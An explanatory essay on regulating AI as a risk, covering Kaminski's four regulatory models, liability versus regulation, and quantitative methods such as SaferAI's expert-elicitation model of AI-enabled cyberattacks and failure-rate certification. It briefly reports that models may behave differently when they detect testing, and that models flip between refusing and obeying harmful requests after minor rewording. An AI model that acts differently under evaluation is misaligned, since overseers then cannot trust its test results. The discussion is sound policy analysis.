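# Models of regulating AI risk and what they assume

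## What does it mean to regulate AI as a risk?

Risk regulation is law that requires someone to assess the harm a technology might do and reduce it in advance, usually on the assumption that people will use the technology anyway. American and European lawmakers developed it over decades for food additives, toxic chemicals, medicines and nuclear reactors. More recently they have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), including software that ranks job applicants, drives cars or helps hospitals choose which patients get extra care.

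*Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), by University of Colorado law professor Margot Kaminski, compares five texts of this kind. The European texts are the General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since 2018, and the 2021 draft of the AI Act. The American texts are a federal bill called the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a Washington State bill on automated government decisions, and the voluntary risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body. The five differ considerably in legal force and scope, but Kaminski found that they all call for steps against inaccuracy and bias before the damage occurs.

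Lawmakers could have banned more uses of AI outright, or left injured people to sue. They chose instead to treat the harms of AI as risks. That choice involves several assumptions, some of which are implied by the word "risk" itself.

### Harm, risk and uncertainty

A harm, as courts normally understand it, has already happened to somebody: an applicant has lost a job, a pedestrian has died. A risk is a harm that has not yet happened, described by how likely it is and how severe it would be. In the simplest version,

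risk = probability of the harm × severity of the harm.

If a software fault has a 1 per cent chance of occurring this year and would cost $1 million, the risk comes to $10,000 a year. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 billion also comes to $10,000 a year, though few people would treat the two the same way.

The AI Act's definition of risk, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also combines the probability of harm with its severity, but it doesn't prescribe multiplying them. *Risk levels*, a plain-language guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that companies face stricter rules when the risk is higher. Spam filters and product suggestions face few rules or none.

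Uncertainty is a situation in which nobody knows the probabilities, or even the possible outcomes. The economist Frank Knight distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. The distinction matters for AI because a law can require an estimate even when nobody is able to make one. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) argues that certain AI technologies present deep uncertainty, with incalculable probabilities and impacts, and that calling them "risks" hides this. This is a theoretical argument in a student paper, drawing on the regulation scholar Julia Black, but it identifies a kind of uncertainty that the two-part definition of risk does not cover.

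Lawmakers who regulate risk rather than harm also look at different facts. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Seen as a harm, the crash had a victim and a culprit. Prosecutors charged the backup driver, who seemed from the video to have been looking at her phone; she eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Uber settled with the family. Kaminski describes the same crash as a risk. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, had no policy for policing phone use on long shifts, and had overridden the automatic braking built into the car, a Volvo. In Volvo's tests, that braking would have avoided the crash seventeen times out of twenty. On this account, a crash like this was likely no matter who sat behind the wheel. Investigators who take this view can fix problems across the whole fleet, but they also accept, mostly without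 saying so, that self-driving cars will stay on the road and will kill some people.

Two further examples differ in how much uncertainty they involve. The first is a hiring tool that ranks applicants. Amazon built one in 2014 and trained it on résumés from a ten-year period in which most successful applicants were men. By 2015 its team had noticed that the program marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and the company decided not to use it. Reporters testing another product found that a bookshelf in the background, or a headscarf, changed a candidate's score. Kaminski cites a figure that as many as nine in ten Fortune 500 companies use some automation to screen or rank candidates, so there are many decisions to examine. An auditor can give a tool matched applications and measure the gaps in how it ranks them, though people will disagree about which gaps are unfair.

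The other example is a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Its developer wants to release it. The harm depends on who gets access, what they attempt, how well their targets defend themselves, and whether they could have succeeded without the model. The developer can test whether the model finds and exploits flaws in software, but it can't learn from these tests how often real attackers will succeed, or whether they will steal a password file or shut down a hospital network for a week. Records of past attacks are of limited help because the attackers had different tools.

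### Acting before the harm or after it

Liability is the main legal alternative, and it applies after someone has been injured. To get compensation, the injured person has to sue and show that the defendant caused the injury, usually through some fault. The prospect of paying compensation should make companies careful beforehand, so liability does affect risk, but each company decides for itself how careful to be. A risk regulator can require a test, a design change or a report before anyone is injured.

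Economists have a standard way of choosing between liability and regulation. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four factors to consider: whether private parties or the public authority know more about the danger, whether those who cause harm could pay for all of it, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. The case for liability is stronger when companies know more than the regulator, because a company that expects to pay for harm will act on what it knows. The case for regulation is stronger when companies couldn't pay for all the harm or are unlikely to be sued, because they then have too little reason to be careful.

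These considerations conflict in the case of the frontier model. Its developer knows far more about it than any agency does, which favors liability. But the losses from a large attack could exceed what the developer can pay, and the victims may never learn that the attacker had help from a model, let alone which one. With the hiring tool, the main problem is the lack of lawsuits, since an applicant who hears nothing back doesn't know that software ranked her four-hundredth.

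*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two approaches formally. In the model, regulation falls short because the regulator lacks knowledge about the risk, and liability falls short because some injurers avoid suit or cannot pay. Using both is generally better than using either alone. The result concerns accident risks in general and predates modern AI by decades, but the reasoning does not depend on the kind of machine involved. It suggests that turning to risk regulation needs justification only where lawmakers intend it to replace liability.

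Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a shorter paper by Kaminski, explains the turn to risk regulation for AI: AI harms tend to be systemic and to occur at scale, their causes are hard to trace, and many have not happened yet.

Scale is perhaps the most obvious reason to regulate AI as a risk rather than rely on individual lawsuits. If the data behind a hiring tool favour men, the bias affects every applicant to every employer that bought the tool. Each loss may be too small to justify hiring a lawyer, even though the total is large. If a regulator gets the vendor to correct the tool, it is corrected for everyone. Regulation of this kind may also involve trade-offs for a whole society, such as between efficiency and fairness, which a judge hearing one applicant's case against one employer is badly placed to make.

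The cause of a harm is difficult to trace because AI systems are opaque and litigants need expensive experts to explain them. Several parties may also have contributed to the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, lists model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and adds that companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. AI agents that operate with less human oversight make causes even harder to trace. The report nonetheless concludes only that the adequacy of existing liability law is uncertain.

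American federal courts mostly reject claims over harms that have not yet occurred. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm is not by itself an injury a person can sue over. A person whose data a careless AI company has exposed may therefore be unable to sue until a thief uses the data.

Some of these arguments are weaker than others. Scholars often cite foreseeability, for example, arguing that a court will struggle to hold anyone at fault if a programmer could not have foreseen what the system did. But if the programmer could not foresee the failure, a risk assessor probably could not either. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated assessments cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only once a system is in use, and that scholars have neglected what the law should do once those harms occur. Kaminski also notes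 that advocates of acting in advance concede the problem of "unknown unknowns".

The tracing argument also has limits, because governments have found ways to compensate people without establishing who caused their injuries. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) cites the American vaccine injury fund, which is financed by an excise tax on every dose. Roughly 60 per cent of its awards come through settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could compensate victims of AI, but it would not by itself make anyone redesign a hiring tool. The argument from scale therefore seems the strongest, because some faults are much cheaper to correct once, at the source, than to litigate a thousand times.

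### From finding a risk to watching it

Most risk regulation follows the same cycle, whoever runs it. The AI Act legally requires this cycle for high-risk systems, which include many systems used in employment. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, companies that provide high-risk systems must run a "continuous iterative process" throughout each system's life.

The first step is to identify what could go wrong, and for whom. The Act requires this for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the vendor of a hiring tool would have to consider women, older applicants and people with disabilities. Guidance from the American employment regulator gives concrete examples, such as chatbots that screen out anyone with a gap in employment, or game-like tests that a blind applicant cannot take.

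The next step is to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The Act requires providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. In the cyberattack example, nearly all the risk comes from misuse. No developer sells a model for breaking into hospitals, so an assessment limited to intended uses would show no problem.

Then somebody has to decide what is acceptable. An engineer can report that the tool ranks women five places lower on average, but whether that is too many is not an engineering question. Lawmakers have answered such questions in different ways. The Delaney Clause, a 1958 addition to American food law, allowed no tolerance for additives that research had shown might cause cancer. Other lawmakers set a risk threshold, a level above which the activity may not go ahead without further safeguards, or require the risk to be reduced until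 the cost becomes unbearable, or weigh the risk against the benefits. Black and Robert Baldwin, whose account of a regulator's tasks Fry summarises, put the choice of a tolerable level before the assessment. That order has a practical advantage, because a developer who has already seen the estimate will be tempted to set the tolerable level just above it.

The next step is to mitigate the risk. The vendor retrains the tool, drops a feature or has a person review rejections. The frontier model's developer trains it to refuse certain requests, or gives the full version only to customers whose identity it has checked. Some risk nearly always remains, and whoever decides what is acceptable then judges whether this residual risk is.

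Monitoring continues after release because conditions change once the assessment is done. Employers start using the tool for jobs its makers didn't anticipate, and attackers find ways around its refusals. Monitors use what they learn to update the list of risks, and the process repeats.

A company can repeat this cycle for years while its product is on the market. The precautionary principle, by contrast, holds that lawmakers should act to prevent serious harm without waiting for scientific proof of cause and effect. Its stronger versions prohibit using a technology until its promoters have shown that it is safe enough.

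There is no agreed definition beyond that, and Kaminski warns against calling precaution European and risk regulation American. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a medicine off the market until it has reviewed the evidence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats reactors the same way. She therefore counts precaution as part of risk regulation in a broad sense, while many scholars use "risk regulation" only for laws that measure and reduce risks and largely accept those that remain. The five AI texts she examines rely mainly on measuring and reducing risks. The draft AI Act banned a few uses and the Washington bill barred some fully automated government decisions, but none of the texts set up a true licensing regime.

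American state politicians seem to share this instinct. *Regulating AI* (2026), an analysis of state policy reports, found that committees presented AI as both revolutionary and unavoidable, which left them only the question of how to manage it. The paper acknowledges that its own analysis read the reports in terms of risks and benefits, so part of the pattern may come from its method. Even so, a committee that regards a technology as inevitable has already ruled out the precautionary question of whether to have it.

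### Kaminski's four models

Lawmakers who choose risk regulation must still decide which kind to use. Kaminski traces the AI texts to four regulatory models, each from a different area of law.

The quantitative model comes from American administrative law of the 1960s to the 1980s. Officials define risk formally, put numbers on it and usually compare the costs of a rule with its benefits. For the hiring tool, they might cap the difference between the selection rates of men and women.

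The public accountability model, which she calls democratic oversight, derives from the National Environmental Policy Act. The US statute requires the body behind a project to assess the project's environmental effects and disclose the assessment before work begins. Disclosure is a major purpose of the law because it is meant to start a debate. Under this model, a city that wanted to use software to rank job applicants would first publish its assessment and take comments.

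The risk-tiered enforcement model comes from Britain's Hampton Report of 2005, which reviewed how government inspects businesses. Under this model, regulators start from the risks they want to manage instead of the rules they have to enforce. They choose how much risk to tolerate, rate firms or activities as high, medium or low risk, and assign inspectors accordingly. Kaminski calls the draft AI Act a clear descendant of this model.

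Under the enterprise risk management model, companies look for risks and reduce them through their own continuous process. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is one example. Companies may do this even when no law requires it, to avoid lawsuits or losing customers. Regulators can encourage them with guidance, the threat of enforcement, or safe harbours, which protect companies from penalties if they follow an approved practice. The results depend heavily on company culture, including whether an employee who has doubts about a frontier model feels able to challenge the managers who want to release it.

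Kaminski says that the list is not exhaustive. She presents it as the set of models that drafters of AI laws have used most often, and she chose her five texts for their influence and variety. Drafters also mix the models, often without saying which one they have in mind, and the same instrument, such as an impact assessment (a documented study of a system's likely effects), can serve different purposes in each. She would keep risk regulation for AI, but she thinks it overlooks some harms and does little for people already injured.

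She leaves out centralised licensing, which forbids an activity until a public authority is satisfied that it is safe enough. She remarks that the centralised, top-down control typical of nuclear reactors was "not at play here". She was describing the texts she had in front of her in 2023, so the remark does not cover later laws or show that licensing would be unworkable for AI. Licensing is still the natural point of comparison, because a public authority decides what risk is acceptable before anyone may use the technology.

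| Regulatory model | Who assesses the risk | Who decides what is acceptable | Who sees the result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | Agency experts, or companies using a method the agency sets | Legislature or agency, through a numerical limit or a cost-benefit test | The agency, and the public where it publishes its reasons | People can measure probability and severity well enough to compare them |
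| Public accountability | The body that proposes the system or project | That same body, after public comment | The public | Outsiders will read the assessment and contest it, and decision-makers will respond |
| Risk-tiered enforcement | Legislature or regulator for the tiers; often the company for its own system | Legislature or regulator | Mainly the regulator | Regulators can tell in advance where the serious risks lie |
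| Enterprise risk management | The company | The company's management | Mostly people inside the company | The company has the knowledge, and enough reason, to reduce risks to others |
| Centralised licensing | The applicant, with review by a public authority | The authority, before use begins | The authority, and the public to the extent the law requires | The authority has the expertise to judge safety and the power to stop unlicensed use |

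## Can the risk of an AI system be measured well enough to set a limit on it?

The quantitative model works only if people can measure a risk well enough to compare it with a limit or with the benefits of taking it. They can nearly do this for some AI failures. For example, a tester can show a car's braking camera thousands of pictures of pedestrians in low sun and count the misses. But competent people's estimates of the risk from a model that might help someone attack a hospital can differ more than tenfold, and nobody yet has the data to settle who is right.

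### Where the numbers come from

Nuclear engineers had a similar problem in the 1970s, when they needed to estimate the probability of an accident that had hardly ever happened. They used probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into smaller events, estimates the chance of each and combines the estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex system.

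A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards. Suppose a reactor loses cooling only if the main pump and the backup pump both fail. If the main pump fails in one year out of 100, and the backup fails to start one time in 50, the tree gives a chance of one in 5,000 a year. An event tree runs forwards from a starting event, such as a burst pipe, and branches on whether each safeguard works, such as the emergency cooling or the containment building. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of the outcome at its end. The arithmetic is easy, but the result is right only if the analyst has thought of every important branch and noticed which failures tend to happen together. If one flood would knock out both pumps, one in 5,000 is far too low.

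American law also began to use numerical measures of risk in the same period. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, in workplace air. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit from ten parts per million to one without first showing that workers at the old level faced a significant risk. According to the leading opinion, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water plainly isn't significant, but a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapour. The justices left the agency to choose its own figure between these two, which differ by a factor of a million.

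Three years later the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a report that regulators call the Red Book. It separated risk assessment, in which scientists estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk management, in which officials decide what to do about it. This helps stop officials from adjusting the science to suit the decision, but the separation is never complete, because someone first has to choose which harms to assess.

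Cost-benefit analysis is one way to make the management decision. An official estimates what a rule would cost and how much harm it would prevent, expresses both in money and compares them. American presidents have required agencies to do this for major rules since 1981. The official has to put a price on things that nobody sells, including lives, which agencies have valued in recent years at roughly $10 million each or more. A fixed limit avoids this pricing, but whoever sets it still weighs the cost of the rule against the harm prevented, without writing the trade-off down.

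The case for all this work is that people can compare, check and enforce numbers. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from landing safely happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, convert this to one catastrophic event in 114,155 aircraft years. The manufacturer knows what it has to show, and an inspector can object if it hasn't. Numbers also expose mistakes. An assessor who predicts that AI will cause a tenfold rise in cybercrime damages has to revise her estimate if losses stay flat, whereas almost any outcome would fit a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime.

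AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. These thresholds appear in their frontier safety frameworks, the published policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. This is weaker than setting a limit on risk, because developers don't estimate how much harm people would suffer from those capabilities. A developer who follows such a policy therefore can't tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk, or whether the reduction is enough.

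### SaferAI's method

Malcolm Murray and his colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, published a method in December 2025 that they hope will fill this gap. (The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already asks developers for "state of the art" risk modelling, but doesn't define it.) When the danger comes from people misusing AI, they calculate

expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

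Getting from there to an estimate takes six steps.

1. Analysts choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. In cybersecurity this gives 560 combinations, so they keep the ones that are realistic, common and likely to change with AI.
2. They break each scenario into the four terms of the formula, and break "success" into the stages an attacker has to get through, such as entering a network and then copying the files.
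3. They estimate every term for a world without AI, using crime statistics, past cases and expert review. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the SaferAI team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one expert. He objected to all three.
4. They pick indicators of what an AI model can do. In practice these are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. They ask experts how each term would change with AI. A typical question is how likely a criminal gang would be to produce a certain kind of malware if a given coding task were the hardest one its AI model could reliably solve. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies in the range. The experts discuss their answers and then revise them.
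6. A computer draws a value for each term from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times across all the experts. The result is a spread of possible annual losses.

An analyst can use that spread to say, for example, that she is 90 per cent confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year if a model scores above a certain level. A regulator could compare that estimate with a limit.

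### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They used the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws from programmes in which companies pay people to find them.

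The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine agreed to take part, which was enough for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. That scenario required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

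In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than with no AI. It rose most for phishing by amateurs. The estimates fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues found that the estimates also fell because the simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the average. A reader could not tell from the totals alone whether an estimate fell because the danger did or because of how a language model fills in a range.

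Both the people and the language model estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared directly. Their probabilities agreed to within 6 per cent on average, but the simulated experts often gave lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, by up to 70 per cent. When all the estimates were combined, the humans' figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. Some of the people also made odd mistakes. One gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for one term however capable the AI was.

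The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions, which seems right, because the same AI model could be well under a dollar limit or far over it depending on which panel's estimates were used. The findings about the direction of AI's effect on risk are more useful. AI seemed to help attackers through every term in the formula, and no single term dominated, so a law aimed only at amateurs gaining new skills would miss much of the increase in risk.

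### What a tenfold error does

Some invented numbers show why such disagreements matter so much for a limit.

| | Attackers | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 2 | 5% | $4 million | $40 million |
| With AI | 120 | 3 | 10% | $4 million | $144 million |
| With AI, if the true chance of success is ten times lower | 120 | 3 | 1% | $4 million | $14.4 million |
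| With AI, if the true number of attackers is ten times higher | 1,200 | 3 | 10% | $4 million | $1.44 billion |

In the first two rows, no term more than doubles, but the total rises 3.6 times because the increases multiply. Increases also multiply within the chance of success. If an attack has five stages and the attacker gets through each one 55 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 5 per cent of the time. Raising the success rate at each stage to 63 per cent about doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

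Suppose a regulator has set the limit at $100 million. The estimate for the AI model is $144 million, which is over the limit. If the experts have overestimated the chance of success tenfold, the real figure is $14.4 million, and the model is not only under the limit but apparently safer than no AI. If they have missed nine out of ten attackers, the real figure is fourteen times the limit. Cost-benefit analysis is just as sensitive to such errors. On the original estimate, a safeguard that costs $20 million a year and cuts the chance of success by three-tenths saves $43 million. With the lower chance of success, it saves only $4 million, which is less than it costs.

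Some errors matter less when estimates are used for comparison. If each attack costs victims $40 million rather than $4 million, the totals with and without AI both rise tenfold, but AI still multiplies the risk by 3.6. An error that changes both totals by the same factor doesn't affect the ratio between them, but it can still change whether a total exceeds a limit. This is the main reason to trust such estimates more for comparing two situations than for approving a product.

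The formula can also give a wrong result when each term is correct on its own, because the terms can affect each other. More people will presumably try an attack once it becomes easier, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model this link between the number of attackers and the chance of success. Modeling every possible link soon becomes unmanageable, because five terms form ten pairs and ten terms form forty-five.

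### Certifying a failure rate

A tester can avoid most of this guesswork by measuring how often a particular system gives a wrong output, rather than estimating harm in the world. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certificate based on such tests. A public authority would first fix the highest failure rate it will accept and the range of conditions in which the system has to work. Levy and Perl compare setting this rate to setting a speed limit, which also means accepting some deaths, and they insist that engineers can't derive the rate from data. The developer would then have to show that the system stays within that rate. The tester needs no access to the system's inner workings.

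One example is a car's automatic emergency brake. The authority lists conditions that might confuse the camera, such as glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, and gives each a share of the permitted failures. The tester takes pictures in which the system has correctly detected a pedestrian, makes many randomly altered copies of each, and records the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, the tester can calculate how often the wrong answer would outscore the correct one, even if that never happened during the test. Averaging over many pictures and adding a margin for sampling error gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if the bound is below the limit.

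Some evidence suggests that the calculation works. Its estimates were off by less than 1 per cent on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, which are small enough for researchers to work out the true failure rate exactly. The braking example, however, is a proof of concept, and Levy and Perl have not certified a real car.

Levy and Perl's choice of limit also looks unworkable. They borrow aviation's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour, and calculate the margin for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula. Shrinking that margin to one in a billion with 99 per cent confidence would require about 2.3 billion billion pictures. At a million pictures a second, the test would take some 70,000 years. The units don't match either, because the aviation limit is per hour and the test measures failures per picture, and a camera takes thousands of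 pictures an hour. Levy and Perl concede that the formula is conservative, and these problems don't rule out certification at a less strict limit, but the method can't support the comparison with airliners.

Language models are even harder to certify. When researchers changed random letters in a sentence to imitate typing errors, the scores often didn't follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. The estimates were still accurate to within 0.2 percentage points in one exhaustive check. The certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, unfair treatment or any input outside the agreed range. It might suit the braking camera, but it can't settle whether a frontier model is safe to release to people who may want to misuse it.

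### How many clean tests are enough?

The simplest test is to run the system many times and count the failures, but even zero failures would prove less than people tend to assume.

Suppose the system fails with probability *p* each time. The chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5 per cent, a clean record would be surprising, and the tester can reject that value of *p* with 95 per cent confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives

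upper bound on *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A thousand trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below three in 1,000. Showing that it is probably below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one fails. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident every 100 million miles, so a company would have to drive its self-driving cars about 300 million miles without one to show that they are at least as safe.

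A failure rate of one in 10,000 may also be too lax a standard for a popular product. At that rate, a chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day would fail 10,000 times a day.

The formula depends on the trials being independent and representative of real use, and trials of AI systems are often neither. Thirty thousand rewordings of 300 requests are closer to 300 independent trials than to 30,000. Testing may also have to start again when the model is updated. Attackers search for a request that works and then share it. Even an attacker who guesses blindly has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts if the failure rate is one in 10,000. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time after minor changes to the wording or format, so a tester who tried only one wording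 could have misjudged whether a model would refuse.

### Failures that nobody listed

Every method so far requires somebody to write down what might go wrong. Nuclear engineers can do this reasonably well, because a reactor has a known set of pumps and valves. A general-purpose language model can write a poem or a computer virus. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, conclude that these open-ended abilities make a complete list of failures unrealistic.

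Tests can omit quite ordinary situations. After an Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe as she crossed the road away from a crosswalk, federal investigators found that the car's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing that way. No number of successful tests at crosswalks would have revealed the problem.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, offers a more systematic way of searching. Assessors start from what a system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect, rather than from familiar accidents. For each item, they ask what could go wrong if the system is very good at it and if it is bad at it. They then trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms, and backwards from harms to the features that would allow them. If Uber's engineers had worked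 backwards from "the car hits a pedestrian", they might have asked where pedestrians actually walk. The procedure makes omissions less likely, but it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

Because some scenarios are always missing, participants at the workshop suggested that many current estimates are lower bounds on the total risk. A regulator therefore has good grounds to act if the estimated risk from the listed scenarios exceeds the limit, but she can't conclude that the system is safe if it falls below. Even the lower bound depends on the accuracy of the estimates behind it, and the SaferAI figures may be too high, since they assume that criminals can get round an AI model's safeguards and that defenders don't adapt.

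### Can anyone check the experts?

A forecaster is calibrated if her stated confidence matches her record, so that events she calls 90 per cent likely happen about nine times in ten. Weather forecasters can become calibrated because they find out the next day whether it rained. Experts on AI catastrophes get no such feedback. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI study, defends expert judgement on the grounds that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it for reactors. The precedent is fair, but reactor experts can base their estimates on decades of records of how often pumps fail.

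Without a track record to go on, the SaferAI team checked whether experts whose estimates were furthest from the group's also gave wider ranges, as they ideally would. The results were mixed, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.8 and an average of 0.38. The check measures only consistency with the group, and all nine experts could be wrong together. Simulated experts add a further problem, because a language model is estimating the danger of language models from text that may share the same blind spots.

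The benchmarks are another weakness. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether a model can deceive people, which is central to phishing, the scenario with the largest estimated increase. The estimators had to infer how well a model would write fraudulent emails based on its skill at hacking puzzles. Their estimates may be accurate, but the benchmarks contributed little to them. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, a concern that workshop participants raised.

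Researchers could get better evidence by giving some volunteers an AI model and others none, then comparing how far each group gets with a simulated attack. Such trials are expensive, and nobody can run one on the hackers of a major intelligence service. They can also only test models that already exist.

### When rare losses dominate

An average summarizes losses well when they are frequent and similar in size, like car repairs, but badly when most of the harm comes from events that almost never happen. The legal scholar Noam Kolt calls such events "algorithmic black swans" and argues that policymakers who focus on AI's pressing harms should also prepare for rare, society-wide ones.

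Suppose criminals using AI cause $10 million of damage in an ordinary year, but one year in 1,000 they bring down a national payment system and cause $100 billion. The average is about $110 million a year, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from a disaster that nobody has seen. If the disaster happens once in 100 years instead, the average is about $1 billion. Twenty years of records would probably look the same either way, because even at one in 100 the chance of twenty years without a disaster is 82 per cent.

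The average also doesn't show whether the losses are spread out or happen all at once. A large country can absorb $110 million every year, but losing $100 billion in a week could bankrupt insurers and close hospitals.

Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates risk of this kind, because they ask experts about the average rather than the worst years, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately. A regulator could then limit the chance of a very large loss, for example by allowing no more than a one-in-10,000 chance per year of damage above $1 billion. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, does part of this. It defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, but does not specify a numerical probability. Leaving the number out may be the more honest choice, because probabilities that small are so hard to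 estimate.

### Fairness, privacy and dignity

Neither SaferAI nor Levy and Perl claim that their methods work for discrimination, although discrimination can be measured. In 1978, American federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring that treats a group's selection rate as evidence of possible discrimination if it is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. An auditor can apply this rule to a hiring tool in an afternoon.

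Several reasonable measures of fairness conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and according to the employer's records 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A tool that shortlists exactly the qualified applicants makes no errors, but it selects women at three-fifths of the rate for men and fails the test. A tool that shortlists 40 of each passes, but it rejects ten qualified men and accepts ten unqualified women. A regulator can't use statistics to decide which of these gaps to limit. The records may also be biased, as Amazon's were, in which case a tool that matches them exactly reproduces the preferences of past managers.

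Harms to privacy and dignity are harder to measure. An official can multiply the chance of a data leak by the number of people affected, but a leaked home address can do far more harm to a woman hiding from a violent ex-husband than to most people. An applicant whom a hiring tool marks down for wearing a headscarf has been wronged even if she gets the job and loses no money. Cost-benefit analysis makes the problem worse because it adds all the harms and benefits together. If the tool saves employers enough time, the savings will outweigh the insult, whatever price the official puts on it.

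Lawmakers don't have to accept that sum, because they can forbid certain uses outright without measuring the risk. The more practical danger is that a regulator with good figures for crashes and none for humiliation will spend her budget on crashes. Similarly, for convenience, SaferAI counted only economic harm in its cyber study, although it recognised that attacks can also cause psychological harm and deaths.

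### Using estimates without trusting the total

People who favour quantitative methods have replies to most of these objections. The most modest is to stop pretending to be precise. Wisakanto and her colleagues have assessors place risks in broad bands, each covering a wide range of odds, and combine these with levels of severity that run up to global catastrophe. They suggest estimating likelihood as

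P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

If an assessor puts these probabilities at 50, 10 and 1 per cent, their product is one in 2,000, and she might report only that the risk lies between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Halving one of her guesses leaves the risk in the same band, while a tenfold error moves it to an adjacent band. Using bands doesn't make the guesses more accurate, but it discourages people from arguing over small differences in the estimate.

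Another reply is to state the uncertainty and let the decision-maker decide how to handle it. In the invented example, an honest analyst might report that annual harm with AI is probably between $15 million and $1.4 billion. The regulator then has to choose which end of the range to compare with her limit of $100 million. Using the top of the range will block some harmless products, and using the bottom will let through some dangerous ones. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the choice should depend on the purpose, since someone enforcing a limit may need cautious, high estimates, while someone deciding which safeguard to try first can use rougher ones.

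Estimates can also improve as evidence arrives. In Bayesian updating, an analyst starts with a degree of belief in each possibility and revises it according to how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that AI-assisted attacks succeed 5 per cent or 10 per cent of the time, then learns that three of 20 attacks succeeded. That result is about 3.2 times more likely if the true rate is 10 per cent, so her confidence in the higher figure rises from 50 to about 76 per cent. The mathematics is sound, but it needs reliable data. Criminals rarely report their failures, victims often keep quiet, and the AI models keep changing while the evidence comes in. For catastrophes there may be no data until it is too late, and Jackson and colleagues admit that risk models exist to avoid waiting for it.

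Several imperfect models of risk may be better than one. Climate scientists routinely compare models built on different assumptions. Two models of cybercrime might produce very different estimates of total losses but the same finding that protecting backups prevents more harm than training staff. That shared finding is enough to decide where to spend money, but not whether a product may go on sale.

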